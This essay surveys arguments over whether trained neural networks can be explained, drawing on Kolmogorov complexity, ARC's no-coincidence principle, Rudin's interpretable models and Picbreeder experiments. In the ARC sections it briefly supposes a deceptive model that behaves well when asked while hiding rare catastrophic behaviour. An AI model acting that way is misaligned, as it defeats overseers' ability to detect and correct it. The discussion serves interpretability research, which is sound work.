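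In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022), the computer scientist Advait Sarkar expects explanations to leave out more as models grow. Studies have found that too much information overwhelms users and defeats the purpose of an explanation. If this limits how long explanations can be, they cannot keep getting longer to match larger models.

A single paragraph, about a kilobyte of text, is a severe limit, though. No one can explain human physiology in that space, but physiologists still explain a great deal of it in textbooks that students learn a chapter at a time. An explanation a million times longer than a paragraph would still be only a thousandth the size of a terabyte of weights. Hendrycks and Hiscott have shown that a complete explanation of a large model is unlikely to be brief, but not that it would be as long as the model.

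Hendrycks and Hiscott do not think that such models are wholly inscrutable. They want researchers to begin with patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather without following molecules. Sarkar makes a similar comparison with physicists, who can model many aspects of a flowing liquid with equations that ignore its particles. An account of a network at that level would be a shorter description, even if it left out detail. Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the hope of reaching such an account by working upwards from neurons and circuits. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison with physics applies to brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and keep a record going back to birth.

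### The counting argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the strongest claim in this group. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that some decisions of a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, are unexplainable even in principle. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His claim excludes simple systems, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses.

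Yampolskiy's example is a network that approves or refuses a mortgage based on a hundred facts about the applicant. It could report the one or two most important facts, but the others also contributed, and without them the decision might have been different. It could instead report all hundred facts and every weight, but that would just be a copy of the network. The same problem arises when the explanation is for another AI. Yampolskiy then treats explanation as a case of lossless compression, which shortens a file so that it can be restored exactly, and uses a well-known proof that no method can shorten every file.

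The proof needs only counting. A file is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, and there are $2^n$ different strings of $n$ bits. Suppose somebody wants to shorten them by more than $k$ bits. The number of descriptions shorter than $n-k$ bits is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{\,n-k-1} = 2^{\,n-k} - 1$$

Each description can stand for only one string, so the share of strings that anyone can shorten by more than $k$ bits is

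$$\frac{2^{\,n-k}-1}{2^n} < \frac{1}{2^k}$$

For $k = 20$ this is fewer than one string in a million. Nearly all strings are therefore close to their own shortest description.

The length of the shortest program that produces an object is called its Kolmogorov complexity. Switching between any two programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, which matters little for large objects. Suppose someone labels each of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 "yes" or "no" by tossing a coin. The table of labels takes 1,000 bits, and the chance that any program shorter than 980 bits could reproduce it is less than one in a million. Now suppose the label is "yes" whenever the number divides by 7. This table is the same size, but one line of code reproduces it and also gives the right label for 1,001. A network could learn either table, and an observer could not tell which from the network's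 size alone.

The computer scientist Shrisha Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turned this kind of reasoning into theorems about explanation. Write $K(f)$ for the Kolmogorov complexity of the function $f$ that a model computes, meaning the whole pattern of its answers. Let $g$ be a simpler function that somebody offers as an explanation. Then, for some constant $c$,

$$K(g) < K(f) - c \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \neq f(x) \text{ for at least one input } x$$

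No $g$ simpler than $f$ can agree with $f$ on every input. If one did, its shortest program would also compute $f$, and that program would be shorter than $K(f)$, the length of the shortest program for $f$.

This theorem implies less about real networks than it may seem to. $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that gives the same answers as the network. A network with a billion weights that only recognised multiples of 7 would have a tiny $K(f)$, and a single line would explain its answers perfectly. The theorem also guarantees a disagreement on only one input, which might be one that nobody will ever use.

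Rao goes further for random functions, like the table of coin tosses, but overstates the result. He states that, for almost all of them, even an explanation only slightly shorter than the table must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. His proof supports that figure only for explanations less than about 18% as long as the table. Someone who copies 900 of the 1,000 random labels and guesses the rest will get about 50 wrong, an error of 5%, with a description a tenth shorter. Even for pure noise, then, accuracy falls gradually as the explanation gets shorter.

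Rao also shows that for smooth functions, whose output changes only a little when the input does, an explanation accurate to a given tolerance may need a length that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This limit applies to the worst case, a function with no regularity except smoothness. A function that depends only on the average brightness of a photograph is also smooth, and it can be described in one line even if the photograph has millions of pixels. Rao also proves that an explanation that only has to hold near one input never needs to be longer than one that holds everywhere. That weakens Yampolskiy's mortgage example, since a reason for refusing one applicant doesn't have to cover every applicant.

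### Trained weights are not random strings

The counting argument applies to strings picked at random from all possible strings. Training fits the weights to highly regular data, so the argument can't be used to estimate how likely the trained weights are to be incompressible. Yampolskiy shows that incompressible strings exist, but he would also need to show that the decisions of advanced systems are among them.

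There is evidence that the weights of ordinary networks are longer than a description of their task performance needs to be. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that researchers had compressed networks for labelling photographs to about 100,000 adjustable numbers before performance suffered, whereas AlexNet, a network for the same task, has over 60 million. More recently, Hendrycks and Hiscott note that models often keep largely the same overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. Networks also tend to keep working when engineers round their weights to a limited set of values.

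This evidence leaves room to defend inscrutability, because a compressed network need not explain the original faithfully. It may score as well as the original while answering some inputs differently, and it may reach its answers by other steps. It may also be unreadable. Lillicrap and Kording stress that people cannot understand even the networks with 100,000 numbers in any meaningful sense.

Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of inscrutability for a similar reason. Anyone who has the training code, the data and the starting weights can repeat the training and get the same network, as long as the computer does the arithmetic in the same order. Together, these are therefore a complete description of the network. For a language model, this description may be longer than the weights because the training text is so large. But a network that learned Go by playing against itself needs no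 recorded games, so a few pages of code and a starting number for the random choices describe it exactly. Its Kolmogorov complexity is much smaller than the size of its weights, but the code doesn't explain why the network ranks one move above another.

Wolfram's automata also have very short descriptions. A list of 27 outcomes in three colours takes about 43 bits. If his view is correct, there is no quicker way to get their results than to run them. A table of coin tosses has no short description, but looking up any entry takes one step. The phrase "no shorter description" obscures this difference. Neither property amounts to inscrutability, since readers can understand a long table if it is well organised and can be baffled by a very short program.

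### What nobody can prove

Two mathematical results are obstacles to proving that a particular large network has no short description. No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so there is no general test for whether a description is the shortest. And in the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that any consistent system of axioms for mathematics has a limit $L$ such that the system cannot prove, of any particular string, that its Kolmogorov complexity exceeds $L$, even though the counting argument shows that nearly all long strings do exceed it.

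His reasoning resembles an old puzzle about "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twenty words", which that phrase has just named. Imagine a program that lists every possible proof from the axioms, one after another, until it comes to a proof that some string has a complexity greater than $L$. It then prints the string and stops. The program has to contain the axioms, some instructions for searching and the number $L$, and writing down $L$ takes only about $\log_2 L$ bits. So its length is about

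$$c + \log_2 L$$

where $c$ covers the axioms and the instructions. If $L$ is large enough, this total is smaller than $L$. The program would then be a description shorter than $L$ of a string that has no description that short. This is a contradiction, so the program can never find such a proof.

The usual axioms of mathematics fit on about a page, so $L$ is small next to a terabyte of weights, and nobody will be able to prove that a given large network is anywhere near its own shortest description in Kolmogorov's sense. Someone who believes that a shorter description exists could settle the matter by producing one. That doesn't make the belief true, since a table of coin tosses almost certainly has no short description even though nobody can prove it.

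It is possible to prove that no shorter description exists if the descriptions have to be in a more limited language. Wolfram used a systematic search to find the smallest rule arrays that compute some small logical functions, so he could be sure that no smaller arrays would work. He saw no obvious structure in these arrays, but he could follow how the larger ones he had built from formulas computed the same functions.

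### A circuit that looked senseless

In 1996 Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex produced a physical device of the kind Wolfram describes, one that seemed to just happen to work. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* reports that he designed an electronic circuit using a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection. The search set the connections on a reconfigurable chip and scored each candidate circuit by its measured performance on the real chip. Thompson deliberately let the search go beyond the methods that engineers use.

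The circuit had to tell two audio tones apart. According to Nautilus, after thousands of rounds the search produced a circuit that did this almost perfectly, with fewer components than any human engineer would have used. Several of its components were not connected to the rest, but the circuit stopped working properly without them. Anyone with only the wiring diagram would have concluded that these components did nothing.

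Thompson then took the circuit apart experimentally and found that it relied on slight electromagnetic interference between neighbouring components. The disconnected parts affected the others through small changes in the local electric fields, which engineers normally try to prevent because they are hard to predict. The circuit failed completely when he copied the layout to another batch of components or changed the room temperature.

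The search that produced Thompson's circuit did not select for designs people could understand, and the result looked senseless, but a person still found out why its strangest part mattered. The explanation was partial. It showed that interference was involved, but not each step by which the circuit told the tones apart. Thompson's circuit was also harder to study than a neural network in one respect, because part of its mechanism lay in the physics of one chip and was missing from the diagram. A trained network's weights and program contain everything that determines its output, apart from small differences in how computers round numbers.

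## The argument that whatever a network does reliably can be explained

A trained network can correctly label photographs it has never seen, whereas a table of a thousand coin tosses doesn't help anyone predict the next toss. Optimists about explaining networks start from this difference. They argue that success on new inputs cannot be an accident and that something inside the network must produce it. They also argue that researchers can find out what it is, which is the hardest step to support.

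### From generalisation to structure

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a general form of the argument. The world contains regularities, so training data sampled from it contain them too. A network that generalises must have learned some of these regularities, and structure forms inside it as it learns them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as compressibility, so such a network contains something for an explanation to capture. They call the ideal account of a network's behaviour, in terms of its own learned structures, its *ur-explanation*. The job of mechanistic interpretability is then to extract an explanation that the network already contains.

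A little arithmetic supports the first part of this. Suppose someone shows a finished network 100 new photographs and asks of each whether it contains a face. If nothing the network had learned carried over to them, each answer would be a coin toss, and the chance of getting all of them right would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}$$

The size of the network makes no difference here, because its weights were already fixed. Success on the training photographs is much weaker evidence, since a large enough network can memorise them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite experiments in which networks trained on randomised data memorised the data and never learned to generalise.

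They also adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "no miracles" argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be a miracle if its representations did not correspond to things in the world. They then extend the argument to researchers' explanations of the network. It would be a strange coincidence for an explanation to correctly predict the activations at each layer, and the effects of altering them, without roughly matching what the network does.

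The second use is more convincing than the first. A false theory can give reliable predictions, as Ptolemy's did when astronomers used its nonexistent circles upon circles to predict the positions of the planets for over a thousand years. But an explanation of a network can be correct even if the theory the network relies on is bad. Pomerleau's network steered by the grass at the roadside, and "it follows the grass" was a good explanation of the network even though grass is a poor guide to driving.

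The step from structure to a usable explanation is much less secure. A network could recognise faces by combining ten thousand rules of thumb, each only slightly better than chance. It would generalise, but its ur-explanation would be a list of all those rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede in a footnote that networks may memorise some answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". They claim only that some networks have learned genuine algorithms, such as the small ones that researchers have found to do clock arithmetic.

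Their definition of structure is also weaker than it seems. A list of a network's answers to every possible photograph would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so AlexNet's 60 million weights are already an extremely short description by comparison. A network's behaviour can therefore be highly compressible even if nobody can compress its weights any further, and pessimists such as Hendrycks and Hiscott are worried about the length of the weights.

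### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the missing premise the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It concerns any "intelligence with implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". In the strong version, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence, and in the weak version they can understand most of its important behaviour.

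Implicit explanatory knowledge is an understanding of how something works that a system uses without stating it. An explanatory complexity class would group intelligences by what they can explain, so that any member could understand any other. The idea follows the physicist David Deutsch. Nobody has defined these classes, so nobody can yet say which networks the principle covers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition to future work, along with how to measure "most".

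The principle would fail if networks depended heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to a network's calculations but which people could never grasp. A network may use many concepts that people lack, but people might be able to learn most of them with effort and a good explanation. The strong principle allows people as much time as they need, along with memory devices and other tools, so it is a claim about what they can understand in principle.

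Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and say that they offer no arguments for its truth. They argue that mechanistic interpretability needs it, and that researchers in the field should consider changing direction if even the weak version is false. That need is a reason to investigate the principle, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true. The word "important" is also vague enough that someone could defend the principle by calling every unexplained detail unimportant, even the unusual cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

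### Four reasons to expect that intelligence is intelligible

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard today's AI as dangerous and poorly understood, but they think people can in principle understand intelligence as they understand other natural phenomena. They give reasons for this optimism in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

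Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the poor record of claims that something is beyond science. Many scientists once believed that chemistry and physics could never account for life. As late as 1903, Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were returning to a "vital principle". Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who make such claims mistake their own ignorance for a property of the thing they don't understand. To suggest that intelligence lies beyond science is to make a bold prediction, though it may sound humble. It implies that scientists a million years from now will understand intelligence little better than scientists did in 2025.

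This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that networks are inscrutable because nobody understands them now. It doesn't show that the next mystery will be solved, because people who compile such records pick mysteries that science has solved. Some claims of impossibility have also turned out to be true. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots solves every equation of the fifth degree. Nobody has a comparable proof that the trained networks in use today are inscrutable, so for now that claim is closer to the position of the vitalists, who had no proof, than to Abel's.

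The second reason is that intelligence is regular. Fire burned in much the same way in many places, which hinted at a common cause, whereas last week's lottery numbers were a one-off with nothing to understand. Human brains evolved among people who chipped handaxes, and more or less the same brains later invented agriculture and nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding a specialised brain area for each of these tasks would have been grounds to suspect that intelligence has no deep principles.

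But this regularity might lie entirely in how brains learn, where Lillicrap and Kording look for compact principles. An engineer's knowledge of reactors could be an enormous collection of details even if her brain acquired it through a short learning procedure.

Thirdly, science seems able to fill some gaps in the understanding of people. Scientists know a lot about single neurons, and everyone can explain that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice, but little is known about the level in between. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that your mother predicts your behaviour better than the best formal models of the brain. She does it without simulating your neurons, so there must be higher-level patterns that nobody has yet written down. Their other example is that some people with amnesia tell the same joke, word for word, again and again.

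Repetition alone is weak evidence that a behavior can be explained. One of Wolfram's cellular automata does exactly the same thing every time it runs from the same starting cell, yet it may have no short explanation. The joke is better evidence because it survives changes in the circumstances, such as where the nurse is standing. Whatever produces it must be insensitive to most details, so an explanation can leave those out, though many details may still matter.

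The fourth reason, which gives Yudkowsky and Soares most of their confidence, is that researchers have already made progress. They take the old advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. "My neighbour is a witch" sounds simpler than Maxwell's equations for electricity, so in what sense are the equations simpler? One answer is to write each hypothesis $H$ as a computer program and count its length $\ell$ in bits. Each extra bit halves the hypothesis's starting weight, and evidence $E$ then shifts the balance according to how probable each hypothesis made it:

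$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{2^{-\ell_1}}{2^{-\ell_2}} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

Suppose that "this coin has two heads" takes ten more bits to write than "this coin is fair", so it starts with odds of 1 to 1,024. Ten heads in a row are certain if the coin has two heads and have a 1 in 1,024 chance if it is fair, so after ten heads the two hypotheses are equally probable. The witch hypothesis starts at a large disadvantage because a program would need many bits to specify what a witch is. It also gives little probability to what actually happened, because a witch could have done anything.

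This explains a part of intelligence that once seemed a matter of taste, but it describes ideal reasoning. No program can find the shortest program for every set of data, so no brain or network can follow the ideal exactly, and the formula does not show what they do instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers wrote it by hand, and anyone who reads the code can see what each part does. If playing chess at that level counts as intelligence, Deep Blue shows that not all machine intelligence is inscrutable. But it was not a trained network, so it leaves open whether *some* machine intelligence is inscrutable.

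### Explaining intelligence and explaining one network

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is "not entirely clear" that a complete and short description of a large language model could exist. Such a model is so big that the machinery behind one behaviour may occur in a thousand places, and the behaviour may have many unrelated causes. Scientists might find ChatGPT hard to understand even after decades of study.

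They reconcile this with their optimism by comparing intelligence to fire. Chemists have explained what fire is, why it happens and how to control it, even though no two logs burn alike and nobody may ever be able to predict which splinter of a log will become the first ember to drift west. An ancient philosopher who watched the embers might have wrongly concluded that people would never understand fire. In the same way, one messy mind doesn't show that intelligence has to be messy.

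The comparison separates the general principles of intelligence from the workings of a particular trained network. Clune's conjecture is about the general principles, so an unreadable language model would not be enough to confirm it, since the way engineers built the model might be what makes it unreadable. A complete theory of intelligence might also leave a particular network mostly unexplained, just as chemistry leaves the embers unpredictable. The theory might then be little help to someone who was refused a mortgage by a network and wants to know why.

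### Why a large enough coincidence should have a reason

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the mathematics of explaining neural networks, is also optimistic about particular networks. Its reasoning starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, mathematicians believe, though nobody has proved, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. If 3 turned out to make up 11% of the digits, they would expect somebody to be able to explain why.

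Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed a precise version in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length and never turn two different inputs into the same output. Neyman asks whether a circuit $C$ on strings of $3n$ bits has the property $P(C)$, which means that no input ending in $n$ zeros has an output that also ends in $n$ zeros.

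Take $n = 5$, so that the strings have 15 bits. An input that ends in five zeros has ten other bits, which can be anything, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such inputs. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of their outputs would have a chance of 1 in 32 of ending in five zeros. On average, 32 of the 1,024 would do so. The chance that none does is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{32}\right)^{1024} \approx e^{-32}$$

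or one in 80 trillion. For general $n$ it is about $e^{-2^n}$, which for $n = 10$ is already $e^{-1024}$.

Some circuits do have the property, for obvious reasons. A circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. Neyman's conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some reason of this kind, and that a computer can check it quickly. More exactly, there is a checking program $V$ that reads a circuit and a string of advice $\pi$ (a label here, not the number), runs in a time that grows only as a power of their length, and meets two conditions:

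- for every circuit with the property, there is some $\pi$ that makes $V$ accept, and its length is at most a power of the circuit's size;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such $\pi$ exists.

Both conditions are necessary, because a program that accepted everything would meet the first and one that rejected everything would meet the second. The advice must also greatly reduce the work, since for $n = 100$ there are $2^{200}$ inputs, far too many for any computer to test.

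A reason in this sense can fall short of a proof. Imagine a 15-bit circuit that leaves the first five bits unchanged and scrambles the other ten with no visible pattern. If an input ends in five zeros, the end of the output depends on only five bits, which have 32 settings. On average we would expect one match, and the chance of no match is more than one in three. Without knowing that the first five bits pass through unchanged, we would have put that chance at one in 80 trillion. Once we know it, the lack of a match is unremarkable, and the luck that remains needs no explanation.

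Allowing $V$ to wrongly accept 1% of random circuits makes the conjecture far easier to believe. If $V$ could make no such errors, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a statement in computer science that most experts think is false. According to *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a follow-up to Neyman's post, even a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones under a plausible extra assumption.

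The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Neyman reports that in experiments with small circuits generated in one particular way, the structure responsible for the property was obvious. But one would expect that of small circuits, and the conjecture covers circuits of all sizes. ARC suspects that, if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A disproof may still be possible, and Neyman writes that one might cause ARC to "lose faith" in the idea that neural networks are explainable.

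ARC is interested in networks because a trained network makes far fewer errors than one with random weights. That would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing in the network's structure caused it. The conjecture applies to networks only by analogy, because it covers one property of one kind of circuit.

Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, has explained which coincidences the principle is meant to cover. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of showing some pattern, about ten will show it by chance, with no further reason needed. This helps reconcile ARC's principle with Wolfram's experiments. Fifty choices between two rules allow more than a quadrillion arrays, so some may well last for exactly 50 steps by luck. A search that finds one has found something that works for no deeper reason, as Wolfram says.

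Luck of this kind runs out when a system has to succeed often enough. There are $2^W$ possible networks with $W$ bits of weights. If they answered at random, the average number that got $m$ yes-or-no questions right would be

$$2^W \times 2^{-m} = 2^{W-m}$$

When $m$ is much larger than $W$, this number is practically zero. A lucky choice of weights could explain success over a single lifetime of 50 steps, but not success on vastly more inputs than the network has bits of weights. So there is a good case that reliable behaviour has a cause in the network's structure, though this leaves open how easily anyone could read that structure.

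### Reasons that people may be unable to read

Neyman says the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for explanations that a computer can use, rather than ones that people can understand. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a network does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$, so detecting it by running the network on random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ runs. A program given the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

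ARC's recent work centers on what it calls the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, every network has an explanation, roughly no longer than its weights, that lets a program estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random testing does in the same time. The program must work from the network's structure and can't simply assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC admits that it has no formal definition of this requirement.

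Such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An explanation that large would not be a full one, meaning a faithful account much shorter than the weights. ARC could therefore be right about every network even if some networks were inscrutable to all humans. Its researchers expect that people will generally be unable to understand networks fully, because the mathematical structures in them are too complex.

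By late 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) believed that it had a working method for networks with random weights, and it had made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. Both are much simpler than a language model. The harder part is to identify the structure that training adds, and in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account, one of ARC's researchers writes that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial case and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

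He also mentions a reason why studying a finished network might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of the code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, there would still be a reason for its behaviour, but nobody could work it out from the weights. ARC proposes to solve this by watching the structure form during training.

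### Facts with no further reason

Memorised facts pose a different difficulty, which David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025 and left sceptical of its plans, describes in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president, and the causes of that lie in American history, not in the network. An explanation based only on the network has to treat it as a brute fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack" in the training text.

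Matolcsi doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between such facts and behaviour that needs explaining. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by ordinary scientific standards, but it would describe Newton's understanding, not the model's. But if researchers accept every learned regularity as brute, they could also accept "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact. ARC most wants to explain that behaviour, because a deceptive model would show it too.

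In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the group now takes a bolder position. It aims to explain everything the network computes while taking only facts about the training data as given, and it prefers the simplest facts that suffice. A fact such as "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so nobody should take it as given. The researcher concedes that some data have no description simpler than the data themselves, and that ARC has not yet tested this part of its plan.

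A measure called *sophistication*, which ARC's researchers have considered using, shows how an explanation could be complete and still contain such facts. It splits the description of an object $x$ into two parts. The first is a program of length $\ell(S)$ that specifies a set $S$ of objects with the same structure as $x$. The second is the information needed to pick $x$ out of that set:

$$K(x) \approx \ell(S) + \log_2 |S|$$

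where $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$ and $|S|$ is the number of objects in the set. Sophistication is the length of the first part when it is as short as possible and the second part looks random.

For the table of 1,000 coin tosses, $S$ is the set of all tables of that size. A few words specify $S$, and the other 1,000 bits record how the coins fell. The table has hardly any sophistication, because "these are coin tosses" covers everything there is to understand about it. For the table of multiples of 7, the rule specifies the whole table, so no further bits are needed.

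A language model presumably lies between the two, with some general machinery and a vast number of memorised facts, such as the name of a president. If the facts make up most of its length, people might understand it much as they understand a telephone directory. If the machinery is long and irregular, a complete list of the facts would do little to explain it. Neither the counting argument nor the no-coincidence principle can establish which is true of a given network.

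## The argument that opacity comes from how networks are trained

How much irregular machinery a network contains may depend on its training. Ordinary training changes the weights only to reduce the error $L$, so if two networks make equally few errors, it doesn't favour the one that people could follow. On this view, today's networks are hard to explain because their makers trained them only for accuracy, and a different procedure might produce equally capable machines that people understand. For example, Wolfram's 50-step array had a solution that anyone could follow, but his random search usually missed it.

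Engineers can build a demand for clarity into the training:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, C$$

Here $C$ is some measure of the network's internal disorder, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Ordinary training is the case $\lambda = 0$. The hard part is finding a $C$ that tracks what people can understand, and the main dispute is over how much performance a network loses in exchange for being easier to understand.

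### Models that people can read from the start

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin argues that in many cases people should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Her interpretable models fit on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a short decision tree or a scorecard that adds up a few points. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

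A hospital case in Nautilus illustrates the danger she worries about. A team in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications. The neural networks were the most accurate. The team also had a set of readable rules, and one of them was to send home patients with asthma, even though they are extremely vulnerable to complications. The hospital had always sent such patients to intensive care, where they did so well that asthma looked protective in the records. The networks had presumably learned the same false pattern, and nobody would have noticed it in their weights.

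The argument also fits a common belief that models people can understand are less accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman called this conflict the "Occam dilemma" in 2001. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman was wrong about a very large class of problems. She explains why using another of his ideas, the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data.

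Breiman had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains all the models that come close to the best one:

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L_{\min} + \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $F$ is the class of models under consideration, $L_{\min}$ is the lowest error that any of them achieves, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. If this set is large, it probably includes something simple.

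Suppose a model flags patients as high-risk above a certain age, which can be any number, such as 63.27. A simple model uses a whole number of years, so every possible threshold is within half a year of a simple one. If the data can't distinguish between thresholds from 61.2 to 65.3, then four simple models fit equally well, with thresholds of 62, 63, 64 and 65. If the data were so exact that only thresholds between 61.42 and 61.44 fit, no simple model would. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes the same argument in general form. It assumes that every complex model lies within a distance $\delta$ of a simpler one, so a Rashomon set with room for $N$ separate balls of radius $\delta$ contains at least $N$ simple models.

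Rudin attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, meaning that the same facts can lead to different outcomes. Two patients with identical records may fare differently, so no model can be close to perfect. Noise also makes complicated models generalise worse, so researchers tend to choose simpler classes of model, in which a larger share of the models perform about equally well.

Rudin first learned that simple models can match complex ones from a project that began in 2007, in which her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. The team used dispatchers' notes and electrical records that went back to the 1880s. Sophisticated methods did no better than logistic regression, which essentially adds up weighted factors. Because the power company's engineers could follow the simple model, they helped the team find faults in the data, which made the predictions more accurate.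 Rudin reports that for most tables of data with noisy outcomes, very small models perform about as well as opaque ones.

Finding a small model can take a lot of computation. Breiman's own 1984 method for growing decision trees relied on rules of thumb and gave mediocre predictions. Modern programs can find accurate small trees within minutes, and for some datasets they can list every good one. So failure to find a simple model is weak evidence that none exists.

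The argument is much weaker for images and language, the areas where people most often call networks inscrutable. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so image labels have little noise, and Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate both fields. Noise alone also isn't enough for the argument to hold. Text is noisy, because several different words could come next in most sentences, yet no model that fits on an index card predicts it nearly as well as a large language model does. Language therefore fails the argument's other assumption, that some simple model performs about as well as the complex ones.

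Even where a simple model exists, it replaces the opaque network without explaining it. Rudin's results show that machines can do many useful jobs in ways people can understand, but someone who shares Clune's suspicion could reply that predicting manhole fires takes little intelligence.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Clune himself has since co-written a paper on how training affects what is inside a network. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared networks that produce the same picture but acquired the ability in different ways. Each network draws by computing the colour of one point at a time:

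$$(x,\; y,\; d) \;\mapsto\; (\text{hue},\ \text{saturation},\ \text{brightness}), \qquad d=\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$$

where $x$ and $y$ give the position of the point and $d$ its distance from the centre. The finished picture therefore displays the network's answer to every possible input. Researchers can also draw a picture of any neuron inside it, by colouring each point according to that neuron's activation there. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it has far too many possible inputs.

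One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures much as people breed dogs. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. Software then altered the parents' networks at random, sometimes adding neurons. Visitors had no target and chose whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network with the same layout random weights and trained it by ordinary gradient descent to copy the skull. The two networks produce pictures that look identical.

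The neurons inside the two networks look very different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The copy has a patchwork of irregular patterns, and its two halves don't seem to match until the final output. Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight widened the mouth and another made the skull wink, while such changes in the copy distorted the skull in meaningless ways. They print only a selection of examples but have published the full set.

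Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copy might be just as orderly when viewed through combinations of neurons rather than single ones. They searched for better combinations and changed many weights at once in random directions. The copy still looked disorderly, while the Picbreeder skull still varied in sensible ways.

They say the copy has a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*. They hypothesize that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce the fractured kind, and suggest that this may be part of why researchers find large models so hard to understand.

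The cause of the difference between Picbreeder's networks and conventionally trained ones is less certain than the difference itself. Picbreeder departed from ordinary training in several ways: it started with tiny networks, it altered them without gradients, and people with an eye for symmetry made the choices. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, so later changes could build on it. Some evidence suggests that having a fixed goal matters more than the search method. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley set Picbreeder pictures as targets and used Picbreeder's kind of evolution, without human choices, to reproduce them. The resulting networks were considerably more bloated than the originals.

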